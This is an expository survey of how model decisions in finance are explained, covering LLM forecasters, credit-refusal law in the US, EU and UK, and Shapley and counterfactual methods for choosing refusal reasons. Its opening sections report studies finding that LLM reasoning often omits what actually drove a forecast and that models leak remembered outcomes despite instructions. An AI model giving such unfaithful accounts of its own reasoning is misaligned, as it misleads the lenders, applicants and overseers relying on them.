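An explanation that a language model writes after its forecast cannot have caused the forecast. Reasoning written beforehand can influence the forecast, because the model generates each word from the words before it, but the answer may already be determined. For example, a model might forecast a rise in a company's share price because it associates the company's name with success, even though the reasoning it wrote first discusses only profit margins. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) warns that even reasoning that makes predictions more accurate may be a rationalisation of the answer.

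One way to test a model's explanation is to remove a piece of evidence and run the model again. Suppose a model forecasts that a share will rise and cites a strong sales report. If deleting the report leaves the forecast unchanged, the report may not have mattered, although other articles could have made up for its absence. If the forecast changes but the reasoning reads the same as before, the reasoning left out something that mattered.

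In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed sources from the evidence given to a model and compared the changes in its forecasts with the changes in its reasoning. The model had 8 billion parameters, and a company had trained it to answer questions about future news events. Among the cases where removing a source had a large effect on the forecast, the reasoning failed to reflect the change in 23%. Across all cases, the correlation between the change in the forecast and the change in the reasoning was 0.22. By contrast, when the researchers inserted fabricated articles, the reasoning failed to reflect their influence only 2.9% of the time.

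When a larger model in the same family was forced to answer before writing any reasoning, it usually gave the same answer with the same confidence as it did after the full process, and the reasoning improved accuracy only slightly. In the smaller model, classifiers trained on the network's internal values tracked changes in the forecast much better than the written reasoning did, with a correlation of 0.57. A bank could train such classifiers only on a model whose internal values it can access, which rules out most commercial services.

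The evidence is not all negative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They used 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases from data on subjects such as health, income and bank marketing. Five other language models acted as the observers. They predicted the answer to the new case twice, with and without the explanation of the original answer. The score is:

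Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30% of their original errors. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own behaviour that an outsider lacks.

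The explanations still fell at least 63% short of the possible improvement in prediction. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. The test measures only whether an explanation is useful for prediction, so an explanation could score well without describing the process that produced the answer. Such an explanation may be enough for a lender that wants to know how a model will treat similar applicants.

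### Forecasts from memory

A language model's training data can also include the outcome of the event it is supposed to forecast. Researchers usually test forecasters on past dates, and a language model may have been trained on text written after those dates. Suppose someone gives a model only the news from February 2020 and asks it to forecast an airline's share price from that point. If the model has learned from later text that the pandemic stopped most flights, it can forecast a fall and cite the airline's debt as the reason. The forecast will be right and the reason will appear to show foresight, but neither is evidence that the model could forecast next month's price.

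Telling a language model to ignore events after the forecast date doesn't reliably work. *ExAnte* (2025) gives examples of models revealing later facts despite such instructions, including when asked to imagine it was December 2021 and forecast Apple's share price a year later. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites evidence that language models can recall past levels of the S&P 500 exactly. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) reports a theoretical result that if a model has memorised the outcomes, nobody can tell from its forecasts whether it has any skill.

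Wang measured the effect with 598 earnings announcements by large US companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. To test memory, Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna only the company's ticker and the dates, and asked it to predict whether the share would beat the market. Wang also ran trading agents twice, once with the company's name and once "blind", with names and dates hidden and prices rescaled.

| Result | Before the training cutoff | After the cutoff |
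|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, direction correct from ticker and dates alone | 59.2% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash agent, gain per trade with the name | +0.33% | −0.26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash agent, advantage of named over blind | +0.30 points | −0.22 points |

The fall from 59.2% to 53.3% is weak evidence by itself, because only 137 of the announcements came after GPT-5.6 Luna's cutoff and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. But GPT-5.6 Luna also made no trades on those 137, and the Gemini agent's advantage from having the name was statistically clear before its cutoff and gone afterwards.

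The memory test is also an extreme version of removing the evidence. Across all the announcements, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 57.9% of the time with no news. The agents that read the headlines, competitors' results, short-selling data and insiders' trades were right at most 54.5% of the time, so any reasons they gave based on the news were for forecasts less accurate than those another model made from memory.

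Removing names from the data does not always stop a language model from recognizing the period. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna economic data with the dates removed, and the model's estimates of a well-known index of US consumer confidence were still within 2.2 points on average. The forecasting system built on the model did not seem to use this recall, because its forecasts did not repeat the errors in the recalled values.

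Researchers have other ways to separate skill from memory:

- *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) scores how likely a model is to recall each outcome and checks whether its forecasts work better where recall is likelier. For Llama 3.3, they did before the December 2023 cutoff but not after it.
- *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) builds a currency portfolio entirely from what the model remembers, and uses it as a benchmark for the model's forecasts.
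- *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* compares the model's output with and without the supplied documents, so that it can reduce the influence of memory on the answer.

None of these methods is conclusive. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) points out that a model may recall a fact under one prompt but not another, and that hiding names can change the task. A drop in performance after the cutoff may also be due to a change in the market.

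The safest test is to make forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, but it is slow. Wang's data include only 75 announcements from after every model's cutoff, and no agent reliably made money on them. As with the American return model, confirming a small edge can take more than a year of results, so a fund that switches language models every few months would never collect that much evidence about any one of them.

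## The legal duty to tell applicants why credit was refused

A lender that refuses someone credit often has a legal duty to explain why. In the United States, the lender must name the main reasons for the refusal. In the European Union, a person refused by an automated system can ask how it reached the result and can contest the decision. Under both bodies of law, the explanation must match what the lender or its system actually did, but it need not show that the model was right about the borrower.

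### What a US lender must tell the applicant

In the United States, the duty comes from section 701 of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), according to the Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011). Congress passed the Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating. Regulation B contains the detailed rules, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been responsible for them since 2011.

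A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to ask for them. Under Regulation B, the lender cannot simply say that she did not meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

The CFPB's official comments on this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, come close to a legal definition of faithfulness. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that used a credit scoring system may cite only factors the system scored, and it may not leave out any principal reason. It must give the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant cannot see what that has to do with repaying a loan. If the hour of application was a principal reason for a refusal, the lender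 would therefore have to cite it.

The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The comments do not require a specific number of reasons but say that listing more than four is unlikely to help.

Lenders often use a sample form with a list of common reasons to tick. Under Appendix C to Regulation B, a lender can't just tick the closest reason if it isn't the one it used. For example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

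Suppose that the applicant with a 20% estimated risk of default had applied to a US lender. Her card use counted most against her, followed by her recent credit applications and her short time at one address. If that breakdown is accurate, the rules would apply to possible letters as follows:

| Reasons in the letter | Acceptable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reach our minimum score | No | Names no factor |
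| Insufficient income | No | Her income counted in her favour |
| Recent credit applications; length of residence | No | Leaves out card use, the main reason |
| Share of card limit in use; recent credit applications; length of residence | Yes | Names the scored factors that raised her risk |

The letter in the last row doesn't show how much each factor mattered or what would have changed the decision. But if the card balance on the applicant's file is wrong, she can see from the letter where to look.

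### Choosing the principal reasons

The comments describe two acceptable ways to choose reasons in a scoring system. Both pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average, taken either from applicants whose total score was at or just above the pass mark or from all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that gives results substantially similar to either.

The average for applicants who barely pass and the average for all applicants can produce different reasons for the same refusal, just as SHAP values change with the comparison group. If applicants who barely pass tend to use most of their card limits, heavy card use will look ordinary compared with them but stand out compared with all applicants. A refusal letter based on either average would comply, because the law requires accurate reasons but allows for more than one accurate list.

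The wording also depends on each factor having its own score, which is true of a scorecard but not of a boosted model with 500 trees. A lender using a boosted model has to calculate each factor's contribution by some other method. It cannot directly compare the results with those of the two approved methods, because those methods need scores the model does not have, so it is unclear how anyone would show that the results are "substantially similar".

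The reasons must also come from the stage or stages that led to the refusal. If the applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must be those the officer considered. If her score is neither high enough for approval nor low enough for refusal, and an officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. If a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must cite the bankruptcy.

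Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score bought from a bureau to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (or five, if the number of recent inquiries is one of them). Under the comments, those factors do not count as the reasons for refusal that ECOA requires, because they explain only the score, and the lender's decision may have depended on other things as well.

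### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

None of these rules mentions machine learning, but the CFPB (2022) announced in May 2022 that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that a lender cannot excuse a vague notice by saying that its model is too opaque to explain. It also warns that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so the lender must be able to check how accurate the approximation is.

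A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), explained that lenders using artificial intelligence could not rely on the sample form's checklist if its reasons did not accurately reflect the lender's actual reasons for refusing credit. This matters more for complex models, which may use data that no standard form lists.

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, in a list of 67 guidance documents, through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It explained the withdrawals in general terms, saying that it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, and that it was cutting back its own enforcement. It did not specifically criticise either circular, and it described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*,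 last updated in April 2026, still lists both as withdrawn.

The CFPB withdrew its interpretation but left the regulation and its official comments in place, so a lender with a black-box model must still give accurate principal reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB is less likely to act against a lender that does this badly, since it said it would not prioritise action against firms that depart from withdrawn guidance. Other federal regulators and the states share much of the CFPB's authority, and applicants can sue under ECOA.

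### What the April 2026 rule changed

The notice duty also survived the CFPB's rewriting of Regulation B in 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, made three main changes:

- It declares that ECOA does not allow claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral policy is unlawful because it harms a protected group disproportionately and has no legitimate justification.
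- It narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit.
- It restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible.

The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress. It does not amend section 1002.9, which contains the notice duty. One of the revised comments repeats that section's requirement that a lender notify applicants whom it rejects for a special credit programme.

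The change affects what an applicant can do with the reasons she receives. Suppose a lender's model relies on postcode, and this leads to more refusals for Black applicants. If postcode was a principal reason for a refusal, the letter must still cite it. Under the old text of Regulation B, the applicant could have argued that using postcode was unlawful because of its effect. Under the new text, she would have to show that the lender used postcode as a proxy, intending to disadvantage people of her race, which is much harder to prove.

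A separate rule of 1 May 2026 removed the reasons for refusal from the data that lenders report to the government about small-business loans, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Researchers will therefore have less evidence about why small firms are turned down, although the firms keep their right to a notice.

A court could still strike down the April rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that on 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule's three main changes. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. None of the three changes involves the notice duty.

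### European rights over automated decisions

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the applicant's explicit consent. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the lender must at least let applicants give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

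Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR entitle a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about its significance and likely consequences. A lender must provide this when it obtains an applicant's data, and again if the applicant asks. The articles do not say how detailed the information must be. Only the preamble, which is not binding, mentions an explanation of the decision reached.

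Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have clarified these rights. The first concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores but leaves the decision to the lender. In December 2023, the CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. If only the lender's decision had counted, the agency could have denied making any decision, while the lender might not have known how the score was calculated.

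The second judgment, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score indicating very good credit standing. The Vienna court hearing her case saw clear signs that this information was false, since the actual profiling had led to the refusal, so the explanation she received did not match the model.

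An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose the applicant's data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert thought the company should also list other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The CJEU, by contrast, held that a person has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court suggested that a company could give a counterfactual explanation, describing the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

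For the applicant with the 20% risk, a counterfactual could be more useful than an American notice. Paying down her card would not have been enough to get her the loan. The notice's list of factors would not show this, but a counterfactual would, because it would have to include another change, such as fewer recent credit applications.

A company cannot withhold everything by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an in camera procedure, in which the authority or court examines the information in private. This gives them a chance to check whether the company's explanation is true.

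### Credit scoring under the AI Act

The leasing industry federation Leaseurope notes that the EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud and those that score companies. Chapter III of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, document the system and make its output interpretable enough for lenders to use properly. Lenders must assign people to oversee the system and tell applicants that they are using it.

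These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date for credit scoring as 2 December 2027.

Article 86 of the Act contains a separate right to an explanation. If a lender bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can require the lender to give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

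The start date of Article 86 is less certain. The omnibus postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the provision that defines high-risk systems is in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027 and that Article 86 does not yet cover any.

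The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive gives consumers a more specific right. When a creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data, they can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. They can also give their view and request a review of the decision. The directive set 20 November 2026 as the date for national rules to apply.

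### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser rules that let lenders make most automated decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions. If a decision is significant and no person was meaningfully involved, the lender must tell the applicant about it, let her respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. She can still request meaningful information about the logic involved. UK courts may take the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments into account but do not have to follow them. The UK has no direct counterpart to Regulation B's list of principal reasons.

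### Factors, logic or a way to contest

| Law | Decisions covered | What the lender must explain | Right to contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Refusals and worse terms, whether by model or person | The principal factors actually scored or considered | No right to human review |
| EU GDPR | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Yes, with human intervention |
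| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on high-risk AI output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not in this article |
| EU consumer credit directive | Credit checks involving automated processing | The assessment, including its logic and risks | Yes, by asking for a review |
| UK data protection law | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | The decision and, on request, the logic involved | Yes, with human intervention |

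American law requires a more precise statement of reasons than European law. A lender can break the law by leaving out one principal factor, and it must give the applicant the reasons, or notice of her right to them, without being asked. European law gives her more scope to act on the explanation, because its purpose is to let her challenge the decision. But she usually has to ask for it, and Article 22 may not apply if the lender's staff genuinely review each case.

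The laws also differ on how to balance accuracy and simplicity. Regulation B's comments put accuracy first, so a lender must give the true reason even if it may puzzle the applicant. The CJEU requires the explanation to be both true and easy to understand, which is hard for a model with many interactions. A counterfactual can meet both of the CJEU's requirements, and the lender can test it by running the model again. But it describes only one route to approval and may leave out factors that Regulation B would require the lender to name.

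An applicant can rarely tell whether the explanation she receives is faithful, because she cannot run the model. A supervisor or a court may be able to tell, but getting an answer can take years. The Austrian customer, whose case concerned a €10 phone contract, won a final ruling in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained its score properly. More than five years later, the courts were still settling what the company had to tell her.

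## How lenders compute the reasons for a refusal

US rules don't specify how a lender that uses a boosted model or a neural network should calculate its reasons for a refusal. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe a procedure they developed at the US bank Wells Fargo. The bank later applied for a patent on it, according to Shanklin and colleagues.

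### From a score to a list of reasons

Nair and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on simulated credit-card data for 50,000 customers. A neural network uses ten features to estimate the probability that a customer will default within 18 months. The lender refuses anyone above 25%, including one applicant whose estimated probability is 29.4%.

The lender first groups features that measure nearly the same thing. Three of the ten features concern late payments, two concern balances, two concern utilisation and two concern credit inquiries, which a credit bureau records when someone applies for credit. The last is credit age, the time since the applicant first borrowed.

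The lender then chooses an approved applicant as the reference. Nair and colleagues use a composite built from the 75th percentile of each feature, with an estimated risk of 1.6%. The log-odds are −4.12 for the reference and −0.88 for the refused applicant, so the gap to explain is 3.24.

Baseline Shapley divides this gap by applying the Shapley formula to the groups. An absent group always takes its values from the same reference, so the software doesn't have to average over a population, and five groups need only 32 runs of the model.

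| Group | Contribution to log-odds | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Credit age | +1.92 | 59% |
| Credit inquiries | +1.17 | 36% |
| Balances | +0.13 | 4% |
| Utilisation | +0.02 | 1% |
| Late payments | 0 | 0% |

Finally, the lender ranks the groups and names the top few. This applicant's letter would cite the length of her credit history and her recent inquiries. Late payments get zero because neither she nor the reference has any.

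Grouping matters more for a second applicant, whose estimated risk is 86%. Without it, the four largest contributions are accounts 30 days late (+1.85), the amount overdue (+1.71), credit age (+1.57) and accounts 60 days late (+0.98). In a letter listing four reasons, three would describe the same problem. With grouping, late payments contribute +4.48 and credit age +1.79.

The reference in this example is far from the cut-off. The cut-off of 25% risk is −1.10 in log-odds, so the first applicant missed approval by only 0.22, while the procedure explained the whole gap of 3.24 between her and the reference. The reasons are accurate for that comparison, but more than nine-tenths of the gap lies between the reference and the cut-off, so they mostly describe why she isn't an excellent applicant.

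### Which approved applicants to compare with

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice of reference matters. They simulated five sets of 300,000 credit records, using their own formula to set each person's risk of default. They fitted a boosted model to each set, refused the riskiest 20% and explained 400 refusals per set. They compared each refused applicant with 50 approved applicants whose estimated risk was just below the cut-off, rather than with one composite, and averaged the results. With six groups of features, this takes 3,200 runs of the model per applicant.

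Late payments were the leading reason for 57% of the refusals, and revolving credit (borrowing on cards and similar accounts) for 26%. When Sudjianto and Burakov repeated the calculation with the true formula instead of the fitted model, keeping the same references, the leading reason was the same for 93.2% of applicants. Agreement this high depends on a very accurate model, and theirs predicted defaults almost as well as the true formula.

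Sudjianto and Burakov changed the reference applicants from a broad sample near the cut-off to those most similar to the refused applicant, meaning those who ended in the same leaf as that applicant in the most trees. This changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants, nearly five times as many as when they replaced the fitted model with the true one.

In one case, the applicant has an account at least 90 days overdue and uses 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. Her oldest account is more than 24 years old.

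| Group | Compared with the broad sample | Compared with similar applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Other three groups | −0.44 | +0.01 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The broad sample also uses 53% of its credit limits on average, so her card use doesn't stand out. Her late payments stand out more, because only 54% of that sample have an account at least 30 days late. The similar applicants have all been late with a payment, which makes her own lateness less unusual. But they use only 27% of their limits, so revolving credit becomes the main reason for her refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change in reasons was especially large.

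Shanklin and colleagues give three reasons for using references near the cut-off. A refusal letter explains why the lender didn't approve someone, one of the methods in the official comments uses applicants who barely pass, and applicants learn more from a comparison with the standard they missed. These are good reasons not to use the 1.6% reference, but they don't help us choose between the table's two columns, because both use references near the cut-off.

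Each set also has a drawback. Similar applicants share her late payments, so comparing her with them understates how much those payments counted against her. The broad sample gives the age of her credit file as the second reason, which is odd for someone who has had credit for more than 24 years. That reason is still faithful to the model, because the simulation's formula treats new files as safer when card use is high, and the broad sample's oldest accounts average under seven years. A lender should probably choose its references before it sees any reasons, since otherwise it could pick whichever gave the most convenient letter.

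The lender must also describe in words what the group of features represents. A contribution of +1.14 from revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem is a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation. Here, the similar applicants have about the same average limit but half the balance, which suggests the problem is high utilisation.

### Conditional weight of evidence

An analyst might want a measure that doesn't depend on a choice of references. Sudjianto and Burakov's conditional weight of evidence is one. It measures how much a group of features adds to what the lender knows about an applicant's risk once it knows the rest of her record:

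Conditional WoE = ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[q / (1 − q)]

Here p is the probability of default given the whole record, and q is the probability given everything except that group. Suppose 10% of applicants with the same late payments, inquiries and other details default, and 20% of those who also have this applicant's card use do. The conditional weight of evidence for card use is −1.39 − (−2.20) = 0.81.

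To estimate q, a lender can fit a second model without the group. Sudjianto and Burakov got more accurate estimates by training the second model to predict the first model's probabilities instead of the actual defaults. The typical error was 0.09 to 0.18, depending on the group, compared with 0.15 to 0.21 for the ordinary method of training on defaults. For instalment debt, where the true values were all close to zero, their method was barely better than assuming zero for everyone.

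For the applicant in the table above, the true conditional evidence is 2.01 for late payments and 1.05 for revolving credit, whichever references the lender uses. But Sudjianto and Burakov say conditional evidence is not a reason for refusal. A reason has to explain the gap between her score and the scores of approved applicants, while conditional evidence measures information about default.

The two measures can differ widely when features overlap. Suppose a credit file records the same missed payment in two columns, which the lender treats as separate groups. Each column adds nothing once the lender knows the other, so both have conditional evidence of zero. A letter based on these figures would leave out the missed payment, even if it was the whole reason for the refusal. In the simulation, revolving credit accounted for 0.42 of the average refused applicant's score gap, but its conditional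 evidence averaged only 0.19, because late payments and inquiries already provide much of the same information about financial stress.

Conditional evidence also depends on whose records the lender has. A lender that has been turning away heavy card users will have few of them in its repayment data. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated such a policy and found that conditional evidence was higher when calculated from approved borrowers than from all applicants. Among applicants the current model refused, the average difference was 0.54 for revolving credit and 0.74 for late payments.

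### When two factors count only together

Even with the references settled, a short list of reasons can leave out the change that would help the applicant most. In a four-factor example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

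Baseline Shapley splits the joint effect evenly, so short history and high utilisation get 2 each. A letter with two reasons would therefore list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit bureau had reported her utilisation wrongly, the letter would not prompt her to check it.

Ranking factors by how far the score would fall if each were corrected alone can also fail. In a counterexample from Shanklin and colleagues, a penalty applies if either of two factors is present. When both are present, correcting just one leaves the score unchanged, so this method gives both factors zero. The table shows the results of both rules for the same four factors.

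| Factor | Baseline Shapley, either rule | Fall if corrected alone, penalty needs both | Fall if corrected alone, penalty needs only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Baseline Shapley gives the same contributions under both rules, although the applicant's best course of action is completely different under each. Correcting one factor at a time distinguishes the rules, but under the second rule it would leave out a penalty of 4, the largest in the file.

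Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law and its purposes don't settle which ranking to use. Dividing the joint effect avoids counting all of it twice, but ranking factors by how much correcting them would matter better serves the aim of helping applicants find errors. A lender could avoid the problem here by naming all four factors, about as many as the official comments recommend, but with a dozen factors it would still have to choose a ranking.

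### Tests of commercial tools

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) reports the largest independent test of tools that compute reasons for refusals. It was done for FinRegLab, an American non-profit research organisation, and updates work first published in 2022. Seven technology companies took part with their products, and five of them supplied reasons for refusals. The researchers also tested four versions of the open-source tools SHAP and LIME.

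The researchers trained models on real US credit records from 2009 to 2017 and drew a random sample of 3,000 credit-card applicants whose estimated risk was above 10%. Each tool had to name the four features that did most to cause each refusal. Nobody knew the correct answers, so the researchers used two indirect tests:

- **Lookalikes.** They found another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse the lookalike too.
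- **Changes.** They moved the four features in a favourable direction where possible and ran the model again. If the features matter, the estimated risk should fall more than it does when four random features change.

The table gives the average share of applicants that the model approved in each test. The complex models are XGBoost and a large neural network.

| How the tool chose features | Complex models, lookalikes approved (lower is better) | Complex models, approved after changes (higher is better) | Logistic regression, lookalikes approved | Logistic regression, approved after changes |
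|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Four random features | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, LIME was only slightly better than choosing features at random. Changing the features it chose raised the estimated risk by a point on average. On logistic regression, LIME did better than SHAP in the second test, probably because LIME fits a straight-line model and logistic regression is itself close to one.

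The results also depended on how the tools used SHAP. Some ranked features by the absolute size of their SHAP values, which can list a feature that helped the applicant as a reason for refusing her. For these tools, the model approved 15% to 24% of the lookalikes. The companies' products were generally no better or worse than the open-source tools, so choosing the right ranking would have helped a lender more than choosing a particular supplier.

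Tools that passed both tests could still give different reasons. For the complex models, two tools that used the largest positive SHAP values shared an average of 1.8 of their four features, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. When the researchers grouped features into broad categories, such as credit utilisation, the SHAP figure rose to 2.25.

The lookalike test is the weaker of the two. People who match on four features tend to match on related ones, so a tool could pass by naming features that are only correlated with the ones the model relies on. The second test changes only the named features, but in a model with hundreds of inputs, changing four rarely has much effect. The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide some feature names, so they couldn't test how features are turned into the wording of a letter.

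Later evidence is more limited. Zest AI's *Model explainability reexplained* (2025) describes an experiment that the company says confirmed the accuracy of its own reasons, but this is weak evidence because Zest AI was testing a product it sells. Lin and Wang's retraining test covered only rankings over all borrowers. A simulation by Caraker and colleagues, however, found that the top reason for an individual refusal can change from one training run to another.

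### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation avoids ranking factors altogether. For a refused loan, the lender has to solve this problem:

Find the x′ closest to x for which p(x′) ≤ cut-off

Here x is her actual record, x′ is an altered record and p is the model's estimated probability of default. Consider again the hypothetical applicant with a 20% risk and a lender whose cut-off is 12%. Suppose the lender runs its model on nine versions of her file and gets these estimates:

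| Card use | Four applications in three months | Two applications | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20.0% | 17.3% | 15.0% |
| 60% | 16.3% | 14.1% | 12.1% |
| 30% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% |

The smallest change that would reverse the refusal is for the applicant both to cut her card use to 30% and to have two fewer recent applications. She could do the second by waiting, because applications stop counting after three months.

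With hundreds of features, a lender can't try every combination, so it needs a way to search. The companies in FinRegLab's study used several:

- One took the four changeable features with the largest positive SHAP values and moved them all in small, equal steps, measured in percentiles, until the model approved the applicant.
- Another tried different values for the six features with the largest SHAP values.
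- A third sorted approved applicants into clusters, looked for clusters close to the refused applicant and gave her their typical values on the features where she was worse.
- Two used optimisation software. One of these programs was a genetic algorithm, which generates many altered records, keeps the best and combines them into new ones.

"Closest" has no single meaning, because someone has to decide how many points of card use are equivalent to one credit application. One option is to measure changes in percentiles, but a change that is small in percentiles may still be very hard for a particular person to make.

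A search may suggest changes a borrower can't make, such as erasing a recent default or adding five years to a credit history in a few months. It may also suggest lowering average card use over the past year while leaving the year's maximum untouched, although the two are linked. Blattner and Spiess therefore told the companies which features could change within 12 months, in which direction, and by how much they usually did. They didn't supply data on which features move together, which would have been complex to document.

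They then asked for a realistic route to approval within a year for each of the 3,000 applicants, ideally with no more than four changes, and averaged the results over the tools:

| Model | Changes proposed per applicant | Applicants approved after the changes | Changes outside the range seen in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
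| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The most successful tool for XGBoost got 98% of applicants approved, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per applicant, too many to list in a letter. One tool for logistic regression got everyone approved with four changes each, but 52% of the changes were outside the range that people in the data had managed in a year. These results probably understate how well counterfactuals work for borderline applicants, because the sample included people far above the cut-off and the researchers didn't report results for borderline applicants separately.

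For about a third of applicants, a tool's route to approval shared no features with the four reasons for refusal that the same tool produced. A lender that wants its letters to explain the decision and also help the applicant may therefore need to list the reasons for refusal and the route to approval separately.

A counterfactual can also go out of date. Nair and colleagues note that lenders estimate from data which feature values reach the cut-off. If the lender retrains its model before the applicant returns, it may refuse her even though she did everything in the letter. This is a particular risk with tree models, whose scores jump at fixed thresholds. The smallest change that would have won approval takes her just past a threshold, such as 30% card use, and the new model may have moved that threshold to 28%.

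Reaching the target may also leave the applicant just as likely to default. Blattner and Spiess give the example of an applicant who pays down her cards with a personal loan. If the model counts the new loan, her score may improve much less than the counterfactual predicted. If it doesn't, the lender will approve someone who owes as much as before.

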